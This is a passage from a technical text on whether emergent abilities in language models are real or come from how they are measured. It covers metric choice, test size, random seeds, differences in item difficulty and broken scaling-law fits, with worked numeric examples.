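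Tasks with several steps behave the same way, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows for chains of reasoning. A model that gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time completes the whole chain correctly 12% of the time. If its accuracy per step rises to 99%, it completes the chain correctly 82% of the time.

Multiple-choice scoring creates jumps in a different way, because it counts only the option the model rates most probable. Suppose five models of increasing size answer a question with two options, and give the right one probabilities of 0.40, 0.45, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.55. Their scores are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right answer, improves gradually from 0.36 to 0.30, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20 (lower is better). A whole benchmark will jump for this reason only if the right answer becomes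 the most probable option at about the same model size for many of its items.

### How fast the loss has to fall

The distortion has limits. If each row of the table were a model ten times as large as the one before, the largest rise in exact match from one row to the next would be 42 points, and the rise just before it would be 14. This doesn't meet the earlier rule for a jump, which requires a rise of at least 50 points after a rise of no more than 5.

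Under the power law, a longer answer does not make the curve steeper on a logarithmic axis. It multiplies the total loss by a constant, which has the same effect as shrinking every model by a fixed factor, so the curve only moves to the right. If p rises in some other way, longer answers can have sharper thresholds, as in the example in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*.

Under the rule, exact match can be at most about 5% before the jump, which means a total loss of at least 3.0 for the whole answer. After the jump, exact match must be about 55% or more, which means a total loss of at most 0.6. The loss must therefore fall about fivefold while the model grows tenfold.

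GPT-3's results on three-digit addition imply an even faster fall in loss. If all the sums were equally hard, an accuracy of 8% would correspond to a total loss of 2.53, and an accuracy of 80% to 0.22. The loss would then have fallen elevenfold for a thirteenfold increase in parameters, while the estimated loss on general text fell by only about 18%. The metric can explain why a smooth change in probabilities looks like a jump, but not why the probabilities for sums improved so much faster than those for text in general.

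### When the test is too small

A small test can hide early progress altogether. A model with p = 0.3 on five-token answers has a true accuracy of 0.00243, or about one correct answer in 410. The chance that it gets nothing right on a test of 100 items is

(1 − 0.00243)^100 ≈ 0.78

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer, the team needs about 1,230 items, or roughly 3 divided by the accuracy. By the same reasoning, a score of 0 out of 100 rules out only accuracies above about 3%. One correct answer is also too few to estimate the accuracy precisely. For a standard error of about a fifth of the score, the team needs enough items to expect about 25 correct answers, which here is about 10,300.

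Schaeffer and colleagues define a test's resolution as the smallest difference it can detect. For accuracy, the resolution is 1 divided by the number of items. A computer can generate as many arithmetic problems as a team wants, but few teams can afford thousands of items written by hand.

A solution that needs fewer resources is to ask the same question many times. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, which samples answers at random until r of them are correct. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r / K. For example, if r is 2 and the second correct answer comes on attempt 40,000, the estimate is 2 / 40,000, or 0.005%. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and stopped sampling after a large number of attempts, such as 100,000.

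Researchers trained two series of models, with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, and found that the small ones succeeded around once in 100,000 attempts and that success rates rose steadily with size. One of the tasks was Emoji Movie, a BIG-bench task that other researchers had cited as emergent. Even the 2.4-billion-parameter model succeeded only 0.26% of the time, so it would probably have scored zero with one attempt at each of 100 items.

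The maximum-likelihood estimate, r / K, is too high on average when r is small. With r = 1 and a true success rate of 0.00243, it averages about 0.015, six times the correct figure. Averaging over more items does not remove this bias. A team can reduce it by using a larger r, or remove it by using (r − 1) / (K − 1) instead, for any r of 2 or more.

PassUntil also needs tasks on which guessing almost never succeeds, because every model would soon pass a four-option multiple-choice question by luck. Hu and colleagues removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It", because a model could produce them by accident. A success rate of one in 100,000 is evidence of progress towards an ability, but it is too low for practical use.

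Hu and colleagues used these fine measurements to check whether the metric argument is sufficient. If the loss on the whole answer follows a power law in model size N, then ln(−ln(accuracy)) plotted against ln(N) is a straight line. The line was nearly straight for Emoji Movie, a date-reasoning task and a programming benchmark. They also tried eight tasks with deliberately unnatural patterns that the model had to pick up from examples in the prompt. In five of these, the line bent downwards, meaning that the loss fell faster than a power law as models grew, which they call "accelerated emergence". The other three had too few successes to judge.

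They also proved that adding steps to a task cannot cause such a bend. If each step follows the power law, the easy steps improve quickly at first and the hardest step limits progress later, so improvement slows down. The evidence for acceleration is weak, though, because each task had 20 items and no model had more than 2.4 billion parameters. Differences in difficulty between items could also bend the line.

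### Three tests of the argument

In their first experiment, Schaeffer and colleagues tested four models from the GPT-3 family, with 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size, but when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly. When they generated more problems, they found that every model's accuracy was above chance. Longer answers reduced accuracy roughly geometrically and increased the edit distance roughly in proportion to length, as the formulas predict.

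This design is strong because it keeps the outputs fixed, so only the scoring can explain a difference between the curves. But it includes few models, and none has between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so we cannot tell from the data whether the edit distance falls smoothly across that 26-fold gap.

In their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues looked for patterns across BIG-bench. They argued that if emergence belonged to the model and the task, it should appear under any reasonable metric. A numerical score showed possible jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In a list of emergent tasks that Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% of the cases used either exact match or multiple-choice grade, the all-or-nothing rule described above.

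The 92% would be more informative if compared with the share of all BIG-bench results that used those two metrics. If most tasks use them, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. A more direct check was to take tasks on which LaMDA models' scores jumped under multiple-choice grade and re-score them with the Brier score, which made the jumps disappear. But Berti and colleagues count only three such tasks, and add that one involving Swahili proverbs showed no jump under the original metric either.

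Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that jumps can appear by chance. They count at least 220 tasks in BIG-bench, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, which gives some 88,000 combinations. With that many, a few would probably show a jump even if no model had changed abruptly.

For the third test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained one set of small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the score rose suddenly under a metric they invented, which counted only images with an error below a fixed cut-off. Other networks classified handwritten characters with accuracy that increased steadily with size, but the score jumped when the researchers gave credit only for getting a whole group of characters right. These experiments prove that a metric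 can create a jump on its own, but not that this happened in any particular language model.

Schaeffer and colleagues made their conclusion more cautious between the preprint and the published version, and the evidence supports the published wording. In the preprint, they wrote that metric choice was "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the published version, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". Both versions state that language models may still have emergent abilities.

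### Putting a number on the jump

The score used to search BIG-bench came from the benchmark's organisers. They called it "breakthroughness", as *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) explains, while Schaeffer and colleagues call it the emergence score. The researcher lists the results from the smallest model to the largest and calculates the change at each step:

emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared changes)

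The sign is positive if the highest result comes from a larger model than the lowest. A perfectly steady rise gets a score equal to the number of steps between models, which is 3 for four models. A rise concentrated in one step scores higher, because one big change has little effect on the median.

Suppose four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90%. The changes are 5, 10 and 70 points, their squares are 25, 100 and 4,900, and the median square is 100. The emergence score is 85 / √100 = 8.5. Berti and colleagues use this example to criticise the cut-off of 100 that, by their account, Schaeffer and colleagues applied. They suggest that scores from 20 to 100 might also count as emergent, although the score in their own example is below that range too. Of the two hypothetical seven-model families used earlier to illustrate a testable claim, the one with a jump scores about 51 and the one without scores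 about 10, so both fall below the cut-off of 100.

A more serious problem is that the emergence score depends heavily on tiny differences between weak models. Results of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 80% give a score of 800, while 0, 1, 2 and 80% give 80. On a test of 100 items, one lucky answer could make that difference. If the first three models score zero, the formula divides by zero. It also ignores the order of the changes and the distance between model sizes, so 5, 75, 85 and 90% would also score 8.5. The score is useful for finding candidates in a large collection of results, but a team testing one claim should use a rule based on the size of the rise over a stated range of scale.

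### Replies to the argument

The most direct objection is that for some tasks, an answer is useful only if it is completely correct. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* gives the example of 15 + 23, where the user wants 38. It argues that although 37 may be closer than −2.591, giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would do little to test addition. Hu and colleagues similarly object that a smoother metric does not explain the sudden rise in exact match, which is the result people care about.

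Berti and colleagues show how arbitrary the credit can be. The correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. If each digit is a token, 2724 is one edit away from it but wrong by 7,000, while 9699 is three edits away but wrong by only 25.

This objection justifies using exact match to judge usefulness, but it does not refute Schaeffer and colleagues, who ask whether the model's outputs changed abruptly. Edit distance can help answer that question even if it is a bad measure of arithmetical skill.

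Wei also argues that a smooth metric is valuable if it lets researchers predict the sharp one, but he had seen no substantial evidence that it does. In 2022, he and his colleagues examined six BIG-bench tasks on which LaMDA's score jumped. The loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models that scored no better than chance, but the researchers could not tell from this where the jump would come. On the three tasks that required written answers, the loss curve had an "elbow" where the score jumped.

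To calculate p^L for a larger model before it exists, a researcher must first extrapolate p from smaller models, and a simple extrapolation would miss an elbow. A smooth curve drawn after the larger model exists therefore doesn't prove that the jump was predictable. A researcher can search through many metrics for a smooth one as easily as for a sharp one. Wei's statement about the lack of evidence is out of date, because Hu and colleagues and others have since forecast some task scores from smaller models, but the distinction between a smooth curve and a successful forecast still holds.

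Wei also argues that some jumps remain under metrics that give partial credit. The 2022 paper shows jumps on three tasks under every metric that BIG-bench provides, including BLEU and ROUGE, which compare the words in an answer with those in a reference text. But a metric that gives partial credit can still change abruptly. BLEU multiplies the proportions of matching single words, pairs, triples and runs of four, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no run of four. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, the version of ROUGE used in BIG-bench, fell steeply when the error rate per token rose only from 0.05 to 0.1. Jumps under these two metrics are therefore weak evidence against the argument that the choice of metric creates the jumps. Abrupt changes in the loss itself would be much stronger evidence, and *Understanding AI from the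 Inside* (2026) concludes from such cases that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

Schaeffer and colleagues also attribute apparent jumps to researchers testing too few large models, which makes a continuous rise look like a leap. Wei accepts that a model with 1,000,001 parameters is unlikely to be far better than one with 1,000,000. He replies that even a continuous curve may be flat up to some size and then rise, and that nobody could predict the rise from the flat part. This is a fair defence of the claim that such rises are unpredictable, but it implies that a few widely spaced models cannot establish how sharp the rise is.

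Berti and colleagues go further and dispute that the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic vanish at all. They see irregularities in the edit-distance curves for several answer lengths. They also point out that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted accuracy on a linear vertical axis to show the jump, but on a logarithmic one to show that it disappears with more data. A logarithmic axis makes even a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest.

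Berti and colleagues are right about the axis. The extra data showed that small models' accuracy was above zero, which undermines the claim that the ability was absent, but it did not make the rise in accuracy any less steep. Their point about irregularities is harder to assess, because four models are too few to distinguish an uneven curve from a smooth one and, as they note, Schaeffer and colleagues gave no statistical test of how well their formula fits.

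### Choosing a primary metric and a companion

The dispute is a reason to use two metrics. The primary metric measures success as the claim defines it, and a second, continuous metric shows whether the model was improving before the primary metric could detect it.

| Metric | Main merit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Measures what users need when only a fully correct answer is useful | Hides partial progress and needs many items at low accuracy |
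| Token edit distance | Gives partial credit and needs only the written answers, so it works for closed models | Ignores how serious an error is |
| Log-probability of the correct answer | Detects progress long before the model can write the answer | Needs access to probabilities, and suits tasks with one correct wording |
| Brier score | Uses the model's confidence in multiple-choice questions | Depends on the wrong options as well as the right one |

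With more than two options, the Brier score can change even when the model's confidence in the right answer stays the same. Researchers usually calculate it by comparing the right option's probability with 1 and each wrong option's with 0, then adding up the squared differences. Suppose a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4. If the other three have 0.2 each, the model answers correctly and its Brier score is 0.48. If one wrong option has 0.6 and the others have 0, the model answers wrongly and its score is 0.72.

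Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured how much this matters, using five model families and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right option correlated above 0.75 with training computation for about 90% of items. When they rescaled the probabilities so that the options added up to 1, the share fell to about 40%. The Brier score did no better than the rescaled probabilities, and accuracy did worse. A team that uses the Brier score should therefore also record the original log-probability of the right option.

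Log-probability can also mislead, because it can improve without any gain in the ability. Suppose a small model gives the correct four-digit sum a probability of one in a million. A larger model that has learned only to answer with a four-digit number, and picks one at random, gives it a probability of one in 9,000. The log-probability has risen by 4.7, but neither model can add. Edit distance can improve too, because random digits are sometimes right. Comparing the correct answer with plausible wrong ones addresses this problem. For 687 + 548, the probability of 1,235 should rise relative to those of 1,225 and 1,135 if the model is learning to add.

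The team can then choose its metrics in five steps, all before it sees the scores:

1. Decide what a partly correct answer is worth. If it is worth nothing, as with a sum, the primary metric should be exact match. If a translation with one wrong word is still useful, it should be a graded metric.
2. Choose a companion that has a known relation to the primary metric. For exact match with one correct answer, use the log-probability of the whole answer. For multiple choice, use the Brier score and the log-probability of the right option. If the developer doesn't release probabilities, use edit distance.
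3. Set the number of items according to the lowest accuracy that would affect the claim. To have a 95% chance of detecting an accuracy of 0.5%, the test needs about 600 items, or repeated attempts at fewer.
4. Add plausible wrong answers, so that learning the format does not pass for learning the task.
5. Write down what each combination of results would mean, including the case where the primary metric jumps and the companion rises steadily.

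To predict exact match from log-probability, the team should convert each item's log-probability to a probability before averaging. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 on half the items and 0.001 on the other half, its expected exact-match score under random sampling is 45%. Averaging the logarithms before converting would give 3%.

Some tasks have no obvious companion metric. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) points out that it is unclear how to choose one for programming tasks, where many different answers may work. Repeated sampling suits these tasks because it needs only a way to check each answer. It also suits models that reason in writing before they answer, because the probability of the final answer depends on that reasoning.

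An alternative for such models is to measure their predictions while they read an expert's worked solution. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) did this with 18 models and six difficult benchmarks. It combined measures such as how often the expert's next token was among the model's top choices, and learned their weights from scores on other benchmarks. The resulting ranking had an average correlation of 0.81 with the models' actual ranking, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on general web text. Loss on general text is therefore a poor measure to use alongside a test of a specific ability.

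## Testing whether a jump survives a change of metric

If a score jumps under both exact match and a continuous metric, the scoring rule alone doesn't explain the jump. It could still be an artefact if researchers tested too few model sizes, trained one model that happened to do unusually well, or averaged over items whose scores move in opposite directions. Researchers can check for each of these, then compare how well a smooth curve and a curve with a break predict results left out of the fit.

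### More points around the jump

The obvious first step is to test models between the sizes where the score jumps, but few developers would pay to train them. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition jumps between 13 and 175 billion parameters. Three more models, evenly spaced between these sizes on a logarithmic axis, would have about 25, 48 and 91 billion parameters. Training all three on the same number of tokens as the largest model would take 94% as much compute as training that model.

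Checkpoints provide extra data points for less compute. A model's loss falls throughout training, so each saved copy shows what the model could do at a particular loss. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. They tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, which gives about 60 to 70 points per model. They also trained 28 smaller models on 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models had similar designs, the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and the same way of splitting it into tokens, so their losses were comparable.

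The researchers tested six kinds of task, each in English and Chinese: trivia, choosing the likely next event, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, examination questions and mathematical word problems. On the first four, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the examination questions (MMLU and the Chinese benchmark C-Eval) and the word problems (GSM8K in both languages), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. Scores from models of different sizes fell on the same curve when plotted against loss, but on most tasks they did not when plotted against computation.

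For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues then replaced accuracy with the probability of the correct option and with the Brier score, and the threshold remained under both. The Brier score started to improve before the threshold, but this was not progress on the task. On four-option questions, a model that ignores the question and always gives option A a probability of 1 has an average Brier score of 1.5, and it can lower this to 0.75 just by giving each option 0.25 instead. A score must be below 0.75 to be better than guessing, and the models reached that level only at the threshold.

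Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the BIG-bench tasks whose jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues re-scored them. By their calculation, only the largest model did better than guessing on those tasks, so the smooth curves across the smaller models did not show a growing ability. The calculation assumes that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each Brier score by the number of answer options, which Du and colleagues inferred from how low the scores were.

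### What a threshold in loss means

Du and colleagues propose to call an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. They write the score, adjusted so that guessing counts as 0, as

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the training loss, η is the threshold and f increases as the loss falls. Nothing in this formula requires a leap at η, and in their graphs the scores climb gradually from there. The threshold is therefore good evidence of a late start but much weaker evidence of a sharp rise.

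A threshold in loss can also explain why an ability appears at different sizes in different model families. If the amount of training data is fixed, loss depends on the number of parameters N roughly as

L = L∞ + (N₀ / N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that even an infinitely large model would have, and N₀ and α are constants. Suppose N₀ is 1 billion, α is 0.5 and L∞ is 1.7. The loss reaches 2.2 when (N₀ / N)^0.5 is 0.5, which happens at 4 billion parameters. If more training data lowers L∞ to 1.2, the loss reaches 2.2 at only 1 billion.

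Because loss depends on the training text and the tokens, the figure of 2.2 applies only to these models. Du and colleagues tested continuous metrics only on the examination questions, so the evidence for a threshold on word problems still comes from exact-match scoring. The late start may also be partly due to models learning the answer format. But the English reading test had a similar multiple-choice format, also with worked examples, and its scores improved from the beginning. Du and colleagues suspect the late-improving tasks are harder.

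Nor do three large training runs show whether every model that reaches the threshold gains the ability, or only some of them.

### Runs that fall into two groups

Researchers usually train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained many small models of each size that differed only in their random seeds. They varied width and depth separately. For a task that involved counting from one number to another, they used 250 seeds per size, trained the models on sequences of up to 30 numbers, and tested them on sequences of 60. For addition, they used 200 seeds per size, trained on numbers of up to 35 digits, and tested on 40 digits.

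At many sizes, some models handled the longer problems well and others mostly failed, with few in between. With only one model per size, a plot could have shown a sudden jump or a nearly straight line, depending on the seeds. The most common result for addition jumped at a certain size, but the average and the share of models with an accuracy above 20% rose more gradually.

In a hypothetical example, failing runs score 0.05, successful runs score 0.9, and only the share of successful runs changes with model size.

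| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs that succeed | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Mean score | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Most common score | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Between the second and third sizes, the most common score jumps, but the share of successes rises by only 10 percentage points. Suppose that 100 teams each train one model of each size. About 51 will see a single clean jump, but at different sizes: 16 at the second, 19 at the third and 16 at the fourth. About 8 will see a flat line, and the other 41 will see the score fall at least once as model size increases.

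A cut-off in the metric could also create two clusters, so Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error as well. They took the loss on the worst-predicted token in each test answer and averaged these losses over all answers. If a model gives the correct tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.2, the error for that answer is −ln(0.2), or 1.61. Averaging over the tokens would have obscured failures, because most digits in a failed answer are still right. The clusters remained under this measure, which, like exact match, lets one bad token spoil an answer but has no cut-off that could split similar models into two groups.

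For a more realistic test, the researchers took Qwen2.5, a family of open models, and replaced the parameters of the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones. They then trained each copy further on a mixture of news text and MMLU training questions. They report 80 runs for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for the mixtures used with the larger model.

With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero. With 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. With more than 20%, every copy scored at about the level of guessing or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter model already reached that level with 10%.

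Zhao and colleagues checked the 10% mixture with Hartigan's dip test, which finds the single-peaked distribution that best fits the results and measures the largest gap between the two. If the true distribution of the loss on MMLU answers had a single peak, a gap as large as the observed one would arise less than once in 1,000 times (p < 0.001). This result does not establish how many peaks there are or what causes them. But the loss on the training text formed one smooth peak, so ordinary noise in training does not seem to explain the clusters.

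### Why the clusters complicate both sides

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that jumps come from the metric. If one model has learned a procedure and another of the same size hasn't, switching to a continuous metric will not remove the difference between them. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, measuring loss even revealed clusters among low-scoring models that did not show up in their accuracy scores.

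These results are equally a problem for the assumption that an ability requires the model size at which a jump appears. In the hypothetical example, a fifth of the smallest models already succeed. Zhao and colleagues did find a minimum size for addition. Successful models appeared abruptly once the network had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, but this was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. The ability therefore had a real threshold, and a scaling curve with one run per size would probably have misplaced it.

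The average across seeds can also jump. In a third experiment, the researchers trained small models from scratch to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds per condition. The training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one, "move the first auxiliary verb". Average accuracy jumped from near zero to about 80% when the share of other training sentences that favoured the correct rule reached 10%. Even then, some models consistently followed the wrong rule and scored zero. On the counting task, the average fell and then rose again as models got wider. It fell because a smaller share of models succeeded, although the successful ones kept improving.

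The Qwen2.5 experiment shows that relearning a skill can succeed or fail by chance, but it can't show how often a model trained from scratch would acquire the skill. All the copies inherited nearly everything from the same original model, which could already answer MMLU questions, and then trained on questions of that kind. The models in the lower cluster also scored below the 25% expected from random choices, so they failed to give valid answers. The two clusters therefore differed in whether they met a task demand, the answer format, rather than in knowledge of the subjects.

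### Variation between full training runs

The best evidence on complete training comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which added nine runs at each of five sizes to the Pythia family, making ten per size. The models had 14 to 410 million parameters, and each trained on about 300 billion tokens. Average accuracy on the benchmarks was mostly consistent between seeds, but two runs of the largest model had sudden spikes in loss and poor final scores. A team whose only run at that size was one of these two might have concluded that the ability declines with size.

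Models with similar average scores can still answer individual questions differently. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how often models with different seeds chose the same option, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement were 25%, a score of 0.5 would mean the models gave the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

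This stability is only weak evidence against Zhao and colleagues, because the models were too small for the harder benchmarks. On four of the eight, including ARC Challenge, models of every size did about as well as guessing, so those four could not show whether some runs gain an ability that others lack.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used ten runs at each of the same five sizes but tested single items instead of averages. One item required the model to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did. The models that learned it did so at widely different points in training, with larger models learning it earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and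 then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints. Checkpoints were usually 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, so the change may have been less abrupt than it looks.

The two studies are compatible, because the average over 100 items can rise smoothly even if each item jumps suddenly at a different time. Baherwani and colleagues tested only elementary skills in models with under a billion parameters, so their results may not extend to more complex abilities. Still, a team with several runs should keep the result for every item and every seed, because averaging may hide the jumps it is looking for.

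Larger models have had fewer repeated runs, and the variation between runs depends on the benchmark. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds. Accuracy varied greatly between seeds, even when the order of the data was fixed and only the starting parameters differed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports three runs with 3 billion parameters. Their average scores were 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5%, but their scores on a grammar benchmark differed by up to 1.6 points. Loss seems to vary less. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter model five times, and the standard deviation of its loss was only about 0.008. Two runs with similar loss may therefore still differ in their abilities.

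A team needs far more runs to measure a gradual change than to see a single success. If 20% of runs succeed, it needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. In the hypothetical example, the mean of ten runs at either of the middle sizes has a standard error of about 0.13, which is larger than the difference of 0.09 between the two means. With 200 runs at each size, the standard error falls to 0.03.

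### Easy and hard items

A score can also stay flat because improvement on some items cancels decline on others. In this hypothetical test, half the items are easy and half are hard.

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 50% | 60% | 55% | 90% |
| Hard items | 20% | 10% | 15% | 60% |
| All items | 35% | 35% | 35% | 75% |

Overall accuracy can stay flat before a jump while performance on easy and hard questions is already changing. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, report this pattern, to varying degrees, in six multiple-choice tasks. They tested 56 models and used a version of the Brier score that ignores how a model divides its probability among the wrong options. Below the scale at which accuracy jumped, performance on hard questions fell as models grew and then recovered. On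 easy questions it rose, fell and rose again, with the second rise starting at roughly the point where overall accuracy began to climb sharply. With this continuous metric, the overall curve was smooth for a test of Persian, but scores on MMLU and arithmetic still rose sharply.

In one hard item, the model must choose the direction in which heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy", an average probability of 0.18, and gave 0.29 to the opposite, "hot to cold without external energy". Wu and Lo suggest that these models overlooked the word "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but not yet how to handle the negation would do worse on this item than one that guesses.

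Part of the pattern may come from how Wu and Lo sorted the items. They called an item hard if the models below the jump did badly on it, and then plotted the scores of those same models. If models learn nothing about the questions but become more confident in a shared, arbitrary preference, such as favouring the first option, their scores will rise on items where the preference happens to be right and fall on the others, while the total hardly changes. The paper's example of an easy item fits this explanation because the correct answer came first and the models' average probabilities declined steadily from the first option to the last. A team can avoid the problem by sorting items with a separate set of models or with difficulty ratings, and by presenting the options in every order.

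Wu and Lo also tested whether the pattern helps predict the performance of larger models. They fitted separate curves to the easy and hard items, using only models below the jump, and averaged the two. This method predicted the rise on MMLU, which a single S-shaped curve missed. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve also predicted a rise, but not its acceleration. However, Wu and Lo chose the shapes of their curves after seeing the pattern, and they located the jump by eye from the full results, which someone with only the smaller models would not have had.

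### Comparing smooth and broken curves

A graph can look bent because of noise or the choice of axis. A fairer way to decide whether the data contain a break is to fit one curve with a break and one without, and see which better predicts points that neither fit used. As *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) explains, the usual power-law formulas cannot represent a curve that stays flat at first and then starts to follow a power law. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that can. With one break, it is

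y = a + b x^(−c₀) (1 + (x / d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error and x is scale. The error approaches a as scale increases, and b and c₀ set the height and slope of the curve before the break. The break comes at d, c₁ is the change in slope there, and a smaller f makes the break sharper. If c₁ is zero, the formula becomes an ordinary power law.

The table shows accuracy (1 minus the error) for two curves that differ only in f. Both break at 10 billion parameters, with a = c₀ = 0 and b = c₁ = 1.

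| Parameters | Sharp break (f = 0.05) | Gradual break (f = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0% | 9% |
| 10 billion | 3% | 50% |
| 20 billion | 50% | 67% |
| 30 billion | 67% | 75% |
| 100 billion | 90% | 91% |

The gradual curve also has a break, so preferring the broken curve does not by itself establish a sharp rise. The team must also estimate f. Even the sharp curve has no vertical leap. It meets the earlier rule for a jump if the team tests only models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, but models of sizes in between show that the climb starts suddenly and then slows down.

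Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with four others on 20 sets of language results, fitting each formula to results from smaller amounts of training data and testing it on results from larger amounts. Theirs predicted best in 75% of cases, including seven of the ten from BIG-bench. They warn that a curve with enough breaks can fit almost any smooth data, so the comparison must use held-out points. A formula with one break has six adjustable numbers, so if a team with seven models holds out even one, the curve is free to pass through every remaining point. If scores start at a known chance level, the team can fix two of the six numbers in advance.

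The method also needs results from beyond the break. For models trained only on four-digit addition, the break came at about 415 training examples, but Caballero and colleagues could predict the rest of the curve only when they included models trained on at least 720 examples. Each point was the average of more than 1,000 seeds, which is more than any team training large models will be able to run.

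### When there is only one run

Most large models are trained only once at each size, and nobody will repeat the run. A success still shows that a model of that size, with that training, can acquire the ability. A single failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because even if 90% of runs at that size would succeed, one team in ten would see a failure. Ten failures in ten runs would be much stronger evidence, but would still be compatible with a success rate of about 25%.

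The usual error bars don't solve this problem, because they only measure how much the score would vary with a different set of questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the fine-tuning of a model, changing only the seed, and found that the variance between runs was roughly twice the variance from the choice of questions. If that ratio held for the test of 2,000 sums, the standard error would rise from 1.1 to about 1.9 points, but it still wouldn't account for runs that fall into two clusters.

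Results from neighbouring model sizes can partly replace repeated training runs. If four smaller models all fail and three larger ones all succeed, luck is a less likely explanation than if only the largest model succeeds. A jump at a similar loss in a second model family would help too, if the team can measure both losses on the same text. Extra checkpoints from the same run are less useful because they share a seed. The team can also train many small models on a simplified version of the task to see whether the results form clusters. Without such evidence, the team can report that the score jumped between two particular models, but not that the ability requires the larger size.

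## Ruling out training data and prompting as the cause

A jump in scores can persist after researchers test more model sizes, use new seeds and change the metric, and still have little to do with scale. The larger model may have been trained on similar tasks, on the test questions or to follow instructions, or it may have been given a better prompt. The difference in scores is then real, but a smaller model with the same advantages might have matched it. Researchers who test animals have a similar problem. They can't interpret a success without considering the animal's previous training and familiarity with the set-up, as *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) explains.

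A difference in training data is most likely to be mistaken for an effect of scale when a scaling curve combines models from different developers or years. Models in one family often share their training text, and when they do, a difference in data can't explain why only the largest succeeds. The data may still determine how large a model has to be to succeed.

### Practice on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examine the effects of using knowledge of the kind of task in a benchmark to train a model, without using the test items themselves. They call this training on the test task and consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Developers' technical reports began to mention such practices in late 2023. For example, the developers of Qwen 1.5 included instructions and answers in the main training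 text, and those of Llama 3 chose their data mixture partly by its effect on benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and by default keeps only the top 10% of the text.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on MMLU and on GSM8K, the benchmark of mathematical word problems. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, and fitted the formula

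accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

where r is the score from guessing, C is training computation, c is the point at which scores start to rise, and α is the slope after that point. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. It came to about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

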